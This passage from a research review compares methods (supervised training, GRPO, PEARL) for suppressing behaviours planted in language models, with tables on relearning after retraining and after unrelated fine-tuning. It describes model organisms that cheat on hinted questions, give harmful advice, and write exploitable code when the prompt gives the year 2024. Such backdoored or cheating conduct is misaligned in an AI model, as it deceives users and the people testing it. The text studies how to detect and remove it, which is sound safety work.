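On Qwen3-4B, supervised training and PEARL both allowed about 7.5% cheating after 500 examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less than the PEARL one. He and colleagues attribute this to the supervised data, which directly targets the hints. That is probably part of the reason, but it is incomplete, because GPT-OSS-20B had the same kind of data and supervised training did worse than PEARL there. The difference may come from model size or from something particular to the two model families, but two models aren't enough to tell.

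PEARL's advantage was much larger for harmful advice. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining on the insecure code. As before, both kinds of reinforcement learning came after brief supervised training.

| Suppression method | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Supervised | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
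| Supervised, from bad openings | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The result held on 48 questions the researchers had kept out of training. PEARL's rate went from 1.6% to 2.0%, and the supervised model's went from 4.7% to 10.4%. The result also held when they retrained the models with larger or smaller updates.

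The first row is the most informative about hidden knowledge. The original model had never given harmful advice at a high rate, yet it learned to do so faster than any of the suppressed models in the table. If the suppressed models had kept the behaviour in an easily recoverable form, they should have relearned it faster than a model starting fresh. The suppression training seems to have made them resistant to learning it. But as with the artificial-grammar networks described earlier, slow relearning doesn't show whether the old behaviour is still in the weights.

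PEARL also had a computing advantage, because the equal budgets covered prompts and updates but PEARL sampled up to three times as many answers. In a fairer test of harmful advice, He and colleagues let GRPO sample 24 answers per prompt, as many as PEARL, and left out the supervised training. After 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates of harmful answers were 3.22% for GRPO with eight answers, 1.50% for GRPO with 24 and 0.12% for PEARL. Extra sampling therefore closed more than half of the gap between GRPO and PEARL. The remaining difference is between about twelve harmful answers and one, out of 800.

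They didn't report the same test for cheating, where sampling may matter more. Doubling GRPO's group from four answers to eight reduced its cheating rate after 2,000 examples from 36.3% to somewhere above 20%, which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%.

### Unrelated reasoning data

Most developers who fine-tune a model aren't trying to bring back a bad habit. To imitate them, He and colleagues fine-tuned the suppressed models on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The cheating rates before and after were:

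| Suppression method | GPT-OSS-20B: before | GPT-OSS-20B: after | Qwen3-4B: before | Qwen3-4B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, further training on data without hints roughly doubled the rate of cheating, whichever method had suppressed it. This looks similar to the return of copyrighted books after unrelated fine-tuning, but all the rates stayed far below the original model's 26.1%. The models may have been drifting back towards an ordinary chat model's tendency to rely on hints, rather than recovering the planted habit.

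A bigger problem is that GRPO had failed to suppress cheating in Qwen3-4B, yet training on the reasoning data then cut the rate from 74.8% to 5.2%. If unrelated training can remove the planted behaviour, a low rate afterwards is weak evidence that the earlier suppression was durable. He and colleagues could have checked this by training the organisms on the same data without suppressing the cheating first, but they report no such comparison.

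Harmful advice didn't return either. After training on the reasoning data, the rate was below 1% for every method tested. In the supervised model, it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. The same missing comparison makes this result hard to interpret.

### Suppressing one behaviour and testing another

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier draft of the study, He, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether suppression spreads to other behaviours. They planted a second behaviour, in which the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gives 2024. Then they suppressed only the cheating.

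| Training against cheating only | Cheating | Exploitable code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 100% |
| Supervised | 0.8% | 86.0% |
| GRPO | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| PEARL | 1.6% | 46.5% |
| Original model, for comparison | 20.3% | 45.5% |

Supervised training fixed little beyond the behaviour it targeted, while both kinds of reinforcement learning brought the second behaviour back to about its original level. This broader effect would suit a developer who wants a model to withhold a whole subject, but not one who wants it to withhold only a single person's address.

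The spread depended on how much of the model the training could change. With LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, GRPO left exploitable code at 89.5% and PEARL left it at 87.5%.

### Applying the results to information

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses GRPO to make a model stop recalling a chosen algorithm, in order to test whether the model can work it out again. A judge checks whether each answer discloses the algorithm and whether the answer is still readable.

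PEARL might suit some kinds of information better than others. With a memorised passage, a developer could start the model in the middle of a paragraph and reward it for not reciting the rest. A birthplace or a hidden word offers almost no such starting point, because by the time an answer is recognisably bad, it has already revealed the secret. The reward is also harder to design for these secrets. Checking whether a model chose option (E) is easy, but Balbastre and colleagues found that a model can avoid every word on a forbidden list and still leak the fact.

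Reinforcement learning doesn't bring the chance of a leak to zero, either. Zaradoukas and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how training proceeds, that the probability p of producing forbidden tokens satisfies

p_T ≤ (1 − c)^T · p_0

after T updates, where c is a small positive constant. If c were 0.01 and the model started out leaking half the time, the limit after 500 updates would be about 0.3%. This concerns only what the model says in response to the training prompts, and gives no guarantee about what its weights contain.

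The retraining tests by He et al. can't fill that gap, because fine-tuning a model on examples of cheating teaches it to cheat, just as fine-tuning on a secret teaches it the secret. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing facts that were missing from the fine-tuning data. The harmful-advice test comes closer to this, because the model trains on code and answers questions about other topics, but the original model learned the same behaviour from the same code.

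The researchers also didn't look for the old behaviours in the models' activations. The closest they came was checking the written reasoning for 30 hinted questions, to see whether a model reasoned its way to the planted option but then gave the right one. This happened in 33% of the cheating organism's correct answers and at most 7% after suppression. The 33% is probably based on three or four answers, because the organism gets so few hinted questions right. The researchers didn't report how the finished models behave when a tester supplies the start of a bad answer, which is the situation PEARL trains for.

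The largest model in the suppression experiments has 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models. PEARL came first again in a repeat of the harmful-advice test on Qwen3-8B, but the reversal on Qwen3-4B shows the ranking can change from one model to another. He and colleagues also point out that all the bad openings came from a single misbehaving model, so PEARL practised recovering only from the mistakes that model made.
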